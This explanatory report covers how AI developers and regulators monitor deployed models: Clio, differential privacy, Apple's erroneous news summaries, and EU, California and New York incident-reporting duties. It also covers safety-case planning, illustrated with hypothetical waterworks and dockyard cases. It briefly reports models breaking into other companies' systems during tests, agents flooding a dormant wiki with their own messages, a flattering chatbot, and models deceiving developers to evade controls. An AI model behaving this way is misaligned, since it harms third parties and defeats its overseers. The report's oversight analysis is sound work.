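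Clio has since become a regular source of usage reports. In 2025, Handa and colleagues applied it to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people bring to Claude (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *URANIA*, 2025). In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design their own studies using the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them.

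The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A safety plan based on that research would have underestimated the stakes of an ordinary conversation.

The pilot also showed that these studies can easily go wrong. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

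Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Claude's descriptions also tend to assume the worst, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group about "overconfidence". The published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements of the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed multiple-choice questions, not the groups, for estimating how common a harm is, and open-ended groups for learning what each category contains.

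Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London attack the results before publication. In two weeks they identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a person's private information can still leak through Clio's layers of protection, and they argue that the Imperial audit did not rule this out. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

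### A guarantee made of noise

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following instructions. Differential privacy, the second approach, sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal. In words, any result must be almost as likely with one person's record in the data as without it. Someone who sees the result can then learn very little about that record. Liu and colleagues give the usual definition in symbols:

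Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

Here *x* and *x*′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, *M* is the randomised procedure that produces the result, and *E* is any set of possible results. The smaller *ε* is, the closer the two probabilities must be and the stronger the privacy. The term *δ*, usually tiny, allows some departure from that limit.

A phone maker might want to know how many of 10,000 phones were used last week to ask an assistant about medicines. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A phone whose true answer is "yes" therefore reports "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for a phone whose true answer is "no". Each report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. With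 *x* and *x*′ as the two possible true answers, e^*ε* = 3, so *ε* is about 1.1, and *δ* is zero.

The phone maker can estimate the total even though it can't trust any single reply. If the true number of "yes" phones is *T*, it expects 2,500 + *T*/2 "yes" replies. To estimate *T*, it subtracts 2,500 from the number of "yes" replies it receives and doubles the result. The coin tosses give the number of "yes" replies a standard deviation of about 43. Doubling raises that to about 87, so the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 170 phones.

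| Phones with a true "yes" | Expected "yes" replies | Typical estimate and margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 ± 170 |
| 100 | 2,550 | 100 ± 170 |
| 10 | 2,505 | 10 ± 170 |

The survey measures common uses fairly well, but it can't distinguish a use that occurs on ten phones from one that occurs on none. As a share of all *N* phones, the margin of error is about 1.7/√*N*, so it shrinks slowly as phones are added. For the margin to be no larger than the true rate, the survey would need about 3 million phones if that rate is one in 1,000, and about 29 billion if it is one in 100,000.

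The error is much smaller if a central server collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. With the same *ε*, the margin is about 3 phones, so ten phones would be easy to tell from none. But the phones' owners have to trust whoever runs the server.

### Apple's false headlines

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that only people who opt in take part, and that their phones add noise to the data before sending it. Apple's servers therefore never receive the true data, so users don't have to trust Apple to protect it.

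Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarises notifications on iPhones. In December 2024, one summary under the BBC's logo falsely said that a man accused of murder had shot himself. The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised only to label the summaries more clearly. After further criticism, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. The feature had also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

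A news organisation publicly corrected the errors after seeing its name above a false story, but Apple may have known about them earlier. Users could report a bad summary from their phones, but Apple had not disclosed how many did, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025).

In April 2025, Apple described how it was using differential privacy to learn what people do with Apple Intelligence. For Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a written description, Apple polls randomly chosen phones to check whether a particular fragment of a description has appeared on them. Some phones return the true answer and others return a random one. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use that term.

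That method works poorly for whole emails, so Apple writes artificial ones, such as an invitation to play tennis. It sends a numerical representation of each to some phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, again with noise. Apple learns which artificial emails are most often the closest match and can use them to test and train its summaries without seeing a real email.

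This should make Apple's tests more realistic, but it probably would not have caught the false headline. The polling measures what people write, and a phone cannot detect that a summary it has produced is false. A developer can therefore know a good deal about how people use its model and still not know how often the model is wrong.

Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and then in the full release. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the new warning in red that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* found that the test version still produced odd results and noted that the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back.

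Outsiders also found the next fault. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that, in a test with 200 invented news stories, Apple's model mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was white, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. The nonprofit's researchers reached the model through the interface Apple offers to app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. They needed no usage data, so Apple could have run the same test before release.

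### Why rare events disappear

Apple promises users that it won't discover rare prompts. This is a drawback for safety planners because the most serious misuse may also be rare. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

This conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better engineering can't remove it entirely. Suppose a planner wants an alarm that has a 90% chance of going off when the data contain one conversation about making a biological weapon. The alarm then has a 10% chance of staying silent. If e^*ε* is 3 and *δ* is zero, removing that conversation can at most triple the chance of silence, to 30%. The alarm must therefore go off at least 70% of the time when there is no such conversation.

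Minimum group sizes also hide rare uses. If Clio requires 50 conversations in a group and looks at 250,000, it will usually miss any use rarer than one in 5,000. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 500, Clio would usually miss any use rarer than one in 500. Small operators would miss even more. The Brussels hospital recorded 14,910 conversations in its months of routine use, so a minimum of 50 would hide any use rarer than about one in 300.

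Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, measured how many topics are lost when a system gives a formal privacy guarantee. Their system, Urania, groups chats much as Clio does but adds noise to the grouping, the group sizes and the keywords that describe each group. They ran it on public chats and compared its topics with those found by a version without privacy protection. Urania recovered 72% of those topics at the weakest privacy setting, with about 3,700 groups, and 8% at the strongest, with about 300.

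Even those settings gave weak privacy protection. e^*ε* is more than 50 at the strongest setting and in the millions at the weakest, which offers hardly any guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has had hundreds.

Even the first step towards more privacy removed 36% of the topic coverage, though only 11% of the groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which. A reader would be unlikely to notice the loss, since a language model that compared summaries from the two versions preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time.

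### Counting a harm named in advance

Researchers have replied that much of this loss comes from searching the data for unknown groups. Planners who already know which rare harm they are worried about can have a model check every conversation for it and publish only the count.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. They first defined several ways a chatbot might undermine a person's judgement, such as confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them. Severe distortions of reality of this kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That could still be over a thousand conversations, enough to sort into groups and describe what happened in them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average.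 Users had similarly seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Even 1.5 million conversations would probably not include a harm that occurs once in ten million, and the checking model's false alarms could outnumber the real cases of a rare harm. Somebody also has to think of a harm before the model can check for it, which was the problem Clio was meant to solve.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) combines counting of this kind with differential privacy. An analyst fixes a list of concepts without looking at the private data. The system limits how much each person can add to the totals and adds noise, and a language model writes a report from the noisy totals alone. The concepts stay the same from month to month, so a planner can follow a trend, which is difficult when each run produces new groups. Razeghi tested the system on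 consumer complaints and product and restaurant reviews, so it is less clear how well it would work on chatbot conversations.

Google has reduced the noise by changing where it is added. Its phone keyboard, Gboard, used to look for new words by having each phone add noise to its own data, which took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that a newer system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. In this system, phones send encrypted data to protected hardware, which adds noise only to the combined results. Adding noise there instead of on each phone is the same change that reduces a margin of 170 phones to 3, but people have to trust the hardware instead of the company.

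*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to AI features. A phone specifies what the server may do with the phone's data, and only noisy totals leave the hardware (Google Research, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Google has used the system to study its Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* suggests using such totals to measure real-world error rates, for instance by checking whether people ignore a suggested reply. That is closer to what Apple needed, but it would miss false headlines that readers believe.

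None of these replies helps with a single severe case that nobody anticipated. To catch such cases, Anthropic's safety staff give up some of the privacy when they use Clio. They switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace a group back to individual accounts. A customer who ordered 300 fake hotel reviews from one account would show up in a safety run but not in a research run. Anthropic limits access to a few authorised people, and it excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention, some of which now have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead. Apple can't make the same exception for text that never leaves a phone, so it will learn of a one-off failure there only if the owner reports it.

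## What must companies and operators report to governments?

An iPhone's owner has no legal duty to report a false summary. The EU's AI Act places reporting duties on operators, a category that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Companies and public bodies that run high-risk systems, and the firms that supply those systems, will have to report serious incidents. American laws put the duty on the developers of the largest models. In every case, the deadline starts only when someone with a duty to report learns of the incident.

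### A fault at a waterworks

Suppose a European water company uses a language model to rank the alarms from its treatment plant, so that staff see the most dangerous ones first. A contractor built the tool on a downloaded open-weight model and installed it on the plant's air-gapped control network. The model mistakes one rare combination of readings for a broken sensor.

On March 1, 2028, contaminated water produces that combination. The tool ranks the alarm last, and staff don't reach it until the next day. Forty people fall ill and one dies. On March 20, an engineer rereads the logs and discovers how the tool ranked the alarm.

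The water company is both operator and host. The contractor is the "provider" under the AI Act because it sold the tool under its own name. The developer that trained the model does not know the plant exists.

### From the operator to the regulator

The Act defines a serious incident by its result. The list quoted in DLA Piper (2025) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If staff had noticed the alarm in time, nobody would have had to report the fault as a serious incident.

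Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. The water company would therefore have until March 21 to tell the contractor.

The contractor then has to report to the authority too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. If the contractor learned of the death on March 21, it would have until March 31, a month after the contamination. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the tool in a way that could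 hide the cause.

Under the draft guidance, the contractor's reporting duties pass to the water company if the contractor has gone out of business or doesn't answer within 24 hours. That keeps the report from getting lost, but the water company would have to investigate a model it knows very little about.

All of this depends on the engineer deciding to reread the logs. If nobody connects the illness with the alarm tool, no deadline starts, and the water company and the contractor have both obeyed Article 73. Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an engineer who looked in October might find that the evidence had been deleted.

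Article 72 is meant to make providers look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them. In its amended form, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 72*, it requires the contractor to collect data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but on an air-gapped network the contractor sees only what the water company brings out. Article 26 requires the water company to monitor the tool and inform the contractor "where relevant", which leaves the company a lot of room to report nothing. The two could agree in their contract to share much of the missing information, for example a monthly count of the alarms that staff moved up the list.

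Nobody in this reporting chain has to tell the model's developer. If other contractors built alarm tools on the same model, their customers' plants may have the same fault. A warning is most likely to come through the regulators, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

### When the EU duties begin

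Reporting from operators to regulators is not yet working. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies these rules from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

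Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act's general starting date remains August 2, 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was postponed. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have no practical effect until the new dates. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due by September 2, 2027, fits that timetable.

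Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If the contractor had sold its first copy of the alarm tool before December 2, 2027, neither the contractor nor its customers would have these duties for that copy or later copies until the design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A tool on an air-gapped network may well run unchanged for years, so this exemption could cover many of the systems developers know least about.

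### Duties on the model's developer

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

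A developer that has never heard of the waterworks can't meet any of these deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, offers some help. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. A near miss can oblige a company that has signed the Code to reassess its whole safety framework. The Code also suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media to see how people use a model. A developer may have few other sources for a downloaded model, but a fault on a closed control network would leave no trace in any of these.

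The developers that have reported incidents to the European Commission so far knew a good deal about what had happened. In July 2026, before making the incidents public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about models that had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

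In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with their own messages. Hennis doubts that this met the Act's definition, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. OpenAI probably reported more than it had to, which is encouraging. The timing is less encouraging, because the activity dated from the spring and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission has not disclosed when it received the report.

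The AI Office can also request information from developers. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests on August 29. Some were about how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers might show which developers have no way of learning about a case like the waterworks.

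People with inside knowledge have other ways to report problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for staff and contractors, a public complaints form, and a channel for firms that build on another company's model. All three are mainly for suspected violations of the Act. An unintentional fault in a model may not violate the Act, so a contractor could find the cause of one and have no obvious place to report it.

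### Military and open-source exclusions

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the same alarm tool served only an army's own operations, nobody would have to file a report under the Act. A European equivalent of Claude Gov would be exempt for the same reason. The Act covers police forces, but they don't have to pass on sensitive operational data.

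The open-source exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, so the contractor could not escape its duties by publishing the alarm tool's code. Developers of open general-purpose models are excused from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk, in which case they have the same incident duties as developers of closed models with systemic risk. If a model does not have systemic risk, its developer does not have to report incidents under Article 55, whether the model is open or closed and even if thousands of operators depend on it.

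### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

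The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

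If the waterworks were in California, its fault would probably not qualify. Nobody stole the model, it deceived no one, and a badly ranked alarm is hard to describe as a loss of control. Even sixty deaths from the misranked alarm would not change that. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

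California also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These reports could be valuable because a company may use its strongest models internally for months before release. But developers can already see nearly everything about internal use, and SB 53 doesn't require similar regular reports from customers' sites. It does let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a water company could in principle contact the state directly.

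New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on incidents and internal use, but it shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline is useful when a developer discovers that someone has stolen its model, but it makes no difference at the waterworks, because the developer never learns of the incident.

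### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

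An auditor could check whether a developer reads the incident reports it receives and acts on them. This would be useful because many controls in developers' public documents have no visible feedback channel. But an auditor who examines a developer's records won't find incidents that never reached the developer.

| Regime | Who has to report | What starts the deadline | Would the waterworks fault lead to a report? |
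|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Water company and contractor | Either learns of the incident | Yes, if someone connects the death with the tool |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model's developer | The developer learns of the incident | Only if the model is powerful enough and someone tells the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Model's developer | The developer discovers the incident | Probably not |
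| New York's RAISE Act | Model's developer | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Probably not |
| White House accord | Six companies, on their own controls | Fixed dates for safety teams, auditors and standards | No |

### What governments could collect

Incident reports alone would not show a regulator how common a fault is. Stein and colleagues list other information that governments could start requesting. Much of it is the data on volumes, sectors and purposes that hosts and application providers already hold. The list also includes minutes of downtime, chat logs that users agree to share, and the numbers of declined requests and closed accounts.

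Company reporting to governments has precedents in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 law. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests, though the companies on the best terms with a government may then supply most of the data. They add that compulsory requests work well only if officials already know what to ask for.

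Pratt and Tanjaya reached similar conclusions in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. They want developers and application providers to share usage figures, incidents, policy violations and summaries of user feedback, and to support research on effects such as job losses. They found that developers collect some of this information but generally don't share it, even as totals. They write that without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can say another is responsible. They recommend that policymakers consider requiring documentation where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

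Request volume seems like the best figure to report first, since it reveals nothing about any single user and most hosts already count requests for billing. California's incident form requires only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so it doesn't show how often a system is used.

For air-gapped networks, a survey would probably work better than any data feed. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. If a regulator asked every water company which AI tools it runs and which model each tool is built on, the regulator could warn other plants using the same model within a day of hearing about the first fault. The answers would contain no prompts, and companies would update them only when they installed something new.

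### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

The objection about cost has already changed EU law. When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they wrote that the compliance burden had turned out heavier than expected. They also dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and asked it instead for guidance with a voluntary template. This helps small suppliers but may make plans harder for regulators to compare. Stein and colleagues also ask who should pay for monitoring, since industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

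The case for secrecy is stronger in some cases than in others. Published figures can help competitors, and details of misuse can teach attackers what works. The water company would reasonably worry about a public document describing how to hide contamination from its alarms. Regulators can address many of these concerns by keeping reports confidential, and California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. But Stein and colleagues warn that complete confidentiality can put commercial interests in conflict with public safety. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of fault and the model involved, but withhold the site and technical details.

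The number of reports depends on how a reportable incident is defined. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the EU's terms as vague, and a cautious company may respond by reporting everything. Including near misses would add more reports. If 5,000 operators each reported ten near misses a year, and an official spent two hours on each, the regulator would need about 60 full-time staff just to read them. Operators could instead send monthly totals for familiar faults and full reports only for new ones. The totals would also show that the reporting channel was still working.

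### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers let outsiders see far more than any of these laws require. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

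OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These arrangements partly address the objection about secrecy, because an outsider can check sensitive records without publishing them. Evaluators might also notice problems that a company had no duty to report or had not recognised as incidents. But both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, whereas bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, and neither arrangement replaces a regulator's power to demand documents.

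Evaluators who work inside a developer also see mainly what the developer sees. They could confirm that OpenAI had received no reports about gpt-oss from water companies, and find out whether OpenAI had asked for any. They would need access to the plant to find the misranked alarm.

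## How can a plan be revised when little evidence arrives?

Planners who can't get into the waterworks can still list their plan's assumptions about it and check some of them from outside. Researchers at RAND, an institute that advises the US military, developed a method for this around the end of the Cold War, when the Army could no longer plan for one likely future.

### Assumption-Based Planning

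*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method that starts from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if false, then pick out those that a plausible event could overturn within the plan's lifetime. For each, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption is weakening. They also prepare shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

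In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates this with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, and the morning's forecast is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

Good signposts are hard to find because most events are ambiguous. For example, the Army assumed that it would keep its leading role in global stability. If the United Nations took its place in one conflict, that would be weak evidence against the assumption. Even if this happened in three of the next four conflicts, the evidence would not be conclusive. Planners therefore have to decide how many such events would count as a signpost.

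A signpost can be useful even if it is only indirect evidence of the thing it concerns. Before building a platform in the Troll gas field, the oil company Shell worried that better relations between the Soviet Union and the West would let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell couldn't observe the Soviet leadership's deliberations, but its planners named politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, anyone could read in a newspaper that Gorbachev had made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

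Dewar and colleagues also give a test for deciding when to act. Planners can wait if they will have enough warning to act before an assumption fails, or if they could act quickly after it fails, even without warning. They should consider acting now if they will have too little warning and the action would take a long time.

This test is hard to meet for AI systems that return little usage data or feedback. OpenAI could wait for complaints about GPT-4o because it could change the model overnight. Anthropic can fix Claude Gov only by supplying a new model, so each model must be deployed with any safeguard it might need in its first year.

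There is little hard evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a planning method in the short term, or by following one plan without a competing plan for comparison. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two important hidden assumptions, but he is the method's main developer. Still, listing assumptions takes a few days' work and needs no data from the field.

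### Switching course on fixed conditions

When a signpost shows that something has changed, planners may still argue for months about what to do. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) try to settle the response beforehand. They work on Dutch water management, and their approach is partly based on RAND's.

Each action in such a plan has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The action's "sell-by date" is when those conditions occur. Planners map the actions they could switch to at each tipping point. They also set triggers, the measured values at which a switch begins.

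Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that current policy for the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the Netherlands' fresh water, will be adequate for about 30 years. Improvements to the present system would add about ten years. After that, the government would have to store more water or reduce demand. They simplified this example heavily and call it a first tentative test.

A sell-by date depends on how fast conditions change. Safeguards that can handle four times the expected medical use last six months if that use doubles every quarter, as in the earlier example, but two years if it doubles every year. Haasnoot and colleagues base their maps on the middle of such a range, which is reasonable when somebody measures the water level and can correct the date. A developer that receives no usage figures should use the earliest plausible date, which is six months in this example.

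The map also shows which options planners may lose. For example, a hospital that stops training its junior doctors to write discharge notes can't easily switch off the tool that drafts them three years later.

### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers traditionally write it before the system enters service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced the idea of a dynamic safety case for aviation. Engineers connect parts of a dynamic safety case to measurements from operation and reopen the argument when a measurement crosses a limit.

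Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through an invented example of an aircraft that steers along the runway with a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when it goes wrong. In 32 tests, the safeguard worked 24 times, or 75%. Suppose the operator later lets the aircraft drift further before disengaging, to get planes off the runway faster, and the safeguard then fails in four of ten uses. Adding the new results to the old gives

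(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

This and a related update raise their risk model's estimate of the chance that an aircraft leaves the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, which is still in the same risk category. When the operator also relaxes a second safeguard, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000 and breaches the safety target, perhaps before any aircraft has left the runway.

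Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening "practical drift". An indicator attached to the safeguard can reveal it before an accident does.

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) choose indicators by going through the safety case claim by claim and asking what could happen in service to defeat each one. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a review. For a self-driving car, one trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. If the reviewers find no good reason why the safety case still holds, the operator has to act, for instance by limiting where the car drives or grounding the fleet.

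AI developers have borrowed the safety case more readily than the monitoring that goes with it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a research topic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) left out monitoring and review to keep its survey manageable.

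### When nobody can read the indicators

If no results arrive from the aircraft, Denney and Pai's formula adds zero to both counts and returns 24/32, or 75%. The estimate stays at 75% until results arrive, however much the operator changes. Assuming that 100 unreported uses had all gone well would be worse, because it would raise the estimate to 94% without any new observations.

A planner could instead give evidence less weight as it ages. If the tests' weight halves each year, after two years they count as six successes and two failures. The estimate is still 75%, but its standard deviation has grown from about 8 percentage points to 14. The planner can set a limit on uncertainty beforehand and calculate when the estimate will reach it.

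Planners can also make the argument depend on data arriving. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes software in which a piece of evidence can count only if a monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The software colours claims green, orange or red, and a claim that rests on several others is green only if all of them are. Under these rules, a broken data feed would keep the argument's top claim from being green.

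Some triggers for revising a plan depend only on the passage of time. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy reopen the self-driving car's safety case if more than six months have passed since someone calibrated the camera. Rushby says in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* that some assumptions are not "readily sensed". Planners can give any such assumption an expiry date and stop treating it as true after that date unless somebody has renewed it.

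### A plan for a naval dockyard

Suppose a navy installs a language model on a dockyard's air-gapped network in January 2027. The model finds pages in repair manuals and drafts work orders, which an engineer checks and signs. The developer gets no logs from the dockyard, but it sells the same model to civilian shipyards that share their results, and it runs a telephone help desk.

| Assumption | Signpost visible from outside | Expires after | Default if nobody renews it |
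|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use the model only for surface ships | Support questions about other equipment | 6 months | Tighten: the model can open only manuals on an approved list |
| An engineer reads every draft before signing | Answers in twice-yearly interviews | 6 months | Tighten: a second engineer checks one order in ten |
| Fewer than 2 in 100 drafts contain a serious error | The error rate at civilian shipyards | 12 months | Tighten: the model finds manual pages but drafts nothing |
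| The dockyard installs safety fixes promptly | A request for each fix, then confirmation | 90 days from each fix | Withdraw the old version |
| Text hidden in a supplier's document can't alter a repair | Published incidents involving this model or similar ones | 12 months | Carry on, while the developer repeats its own attack tests |

In April, the help desk gets two questions about submarine pumps. One question might have come from a curious trainee, so the developer had decided in advance to call the navy if two came in a quarter. The developer calls and learns that the submarine workshop has begun borrowing the tool. It can now test the model on submarine manuals or ask the navy to block them.

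The June interviews are harder to arrange because everyone at the dockyard is busy, but the developer can keep them short by asking ten yes-or-no questions. RAND's researchers set the same limit when they wanted experts to think about the distant future, telling them to imagine waking after 30 years asleep with ten yes-or-no questions to ask about the world. At the dockyard, a question such as "Has anyone signed a draft unread this month?" takes a minute to answer, and a security officer can clear a "yes" for release much more easily than a log.

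If the interviews don't happen at all, the second assumption expires in July and the extra checks begin. Checking 200 of the month's 2,000 orders, at ten minutes each, takes about 33 hours of staff time. The dockyard would also learn from the checks whether its engineers were reading the drafts, even if the developer never heard the results. If 2% of signed orders contained a serious error, 200 careful checks would find about four, and the chance of finding none would be under 2%.

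The last assumption shows why a default can't replace a safeguard. If a fix takes four months to test and install, and attackers might copy a published trick within weeks, the warning would come too late. By Dewar and colleagues' test, the dockyard should therefore strip hidden text from suppliers' documents from the start. That protection would make carrying on easier to defend.

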